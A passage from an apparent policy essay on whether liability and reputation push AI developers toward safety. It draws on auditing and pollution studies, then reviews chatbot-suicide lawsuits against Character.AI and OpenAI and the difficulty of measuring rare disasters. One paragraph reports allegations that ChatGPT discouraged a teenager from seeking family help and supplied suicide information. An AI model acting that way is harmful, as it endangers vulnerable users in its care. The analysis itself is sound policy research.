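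The other experiment changed who paid the auditors. Factories in Gujarat normally hired their own auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Ball's plan for AI could lead to similar false reporting, because each developer would choose the private body that audits it.

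A firm can also lose customers and investors. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) examined American companies that regulators had accused of falsifying their accounts. For every dollar the companies paid in legal penalties, they lost about another $7.50 in share value because of damage to their reputations. The researchers calculated this by subtracting the other losses they could estimate from the total fall in share value, so the figure may include costs they missed.

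Reputation appears to matter much less when a company hurts strangers. In a 2005 study of environmental violations, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that companies lost about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them, so little of the loss could be attributed to damaged reputation. A plausible reason is that investors stop trusting a company that lies to them, but a paper mill's customers can keep buying from it when its pollution harms other people. Concern for its reputation may therefore lead an AI developer to protect its own users but give it little reason to protect others who might be harmed by a cyberattack.

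### Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

The suits over chatbot users' deaths are the closest thing so far to a test of liability on AI developers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech, and allowed product-liability claims about the app's design. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and settlements in January 2026 ended the case before a jury could decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. Character.AI's bankruptcy that October would normally pause any suits still pending against it.

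Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. They allege that its chatbot, ChatGPT, discouraged their 16-year-old son from seeking help from his family and gave him information about suicide. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its reply that November, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards. That month, other families and users filed seven more suits against OpenAI, four of them over suicides.

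Both companies changed their products while this was happening.

| Date | Lawsuits | Other pressure | Safety changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Wide press coverage | Character.AI announces pop-ups with a suicide helpline and stricter filters for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Texas opens an investigation | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
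| August and September 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI; three more families sue Character.AI | A federal regulator questions seven companies; parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| October 2025 | Earlier suits continue | California passes a law on companion chatbots; senators propose banning them for minors | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |

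Character.AI announced its first set of changes on the day Garcia sued, and OpenAI published its plans on the day the Raines did. A company can't design a new safeguard in a day, so at least some of this work must have begun earlier. The companies may have expected to be sued, or they may have been responding to the deaths themselves, to journalists or to their own staff. The lawsuits probably influenced when they made the announcements, but we can't infer much from that about whether they would have made the changes anyway.

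By the autumn of 2025, the effects of the lawsuits could not be separated from those of political pressure. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats one day after the senators introduced their bill. But the lawsuits had helped to create that pressure, because Raine's father and Garcia were among the parents who testified. So even if the bill caused the ban, the lawsuits may have caused it indirectly.

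A comparison with other companies doesn't settle the question either. Meta was not a defendant in these cases, but in August 2025 it also restricted what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers, after Reuters published its internal rules for the chatbots. This suggests that bad publicity can be enough to change what a firm does. However, Meta was already facing many lawsuits over teenagers' use of its social networks, so it also had reason to worry about liability.

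There is also little independent evidence that the changes protected anyone. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a new version of its model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in conversations about mental health, by OpenAI's own standards. Parental controls help only if a parent sets them up and the child uses the linked account. To show that these measures prevent suicides, a researcher would need to compare similar users with and without them, and the companies hold most of the data.

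### From frequent accidents to rare ones

The older studies give good reason to expect AI developers to respond to liability for frequent harms. A developer can count complaints about dangerous medical advice, try a fix and see whether complaints fall, much as a driller can learn from violations. As in those studies, a company's leaders can also expect to still be at the company when the claims arrive.

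The findings apply less well to a catastrophe that has never happened. Texas drillers already knew how to plug a well and prevent most blowouts, so the law only had to make them pay to do it. AI developers don't know how to prevent some of the failures that worry people most. Liability might encourage them to learn how, but none of these studies tests whether it leads firms to solve a safety problem that nobody yet understands.

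The speed of AI development makes the comparison harder still. If a typical lawsuit over an AI system took about seven years, like one over a medical device, the developer would have replaced the system many times before the case ended. Device makers delayed new versions of the product they were defending in court, but an AI developer that waited that long could lose its whole market. It will probably keep releasing new models instead, and each may bring dangers that weren't examined in the lawsuit.

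Even a large effect on rare disasters would be almost impossible to detect. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and stronger liability cuts this to 0.5%. A researcher would need to observe about 4,700 developer-years with the stronger rule and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. With ten developers in each group, that would take 470 years. Blowouts in Texas were common enough to study, at about eight a month for every 1,000 active rigs.

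It is also hard to find developers that a change in liability doesn't affect. Akey and Appel could compare factories because each one falls under the courts of the region where it is located. A frontier developer usually offers the same model across the country, so a stricter law in one state may change what it does in every state or not at all.

Researchers could instead study outcomes that happen more often, such as how many staff work on safety, how long developers test each model and how many near misses they report. California's SB 53 will supply some of this information. The number of incidents is a poor measure by itself, because a developer that searches harder for them will report more even as its systems become safer. To make the counts comparable, outside experts would have to search for failures in the same way at every developer, as the auditors in Gujarat did when their work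 was rechecked.
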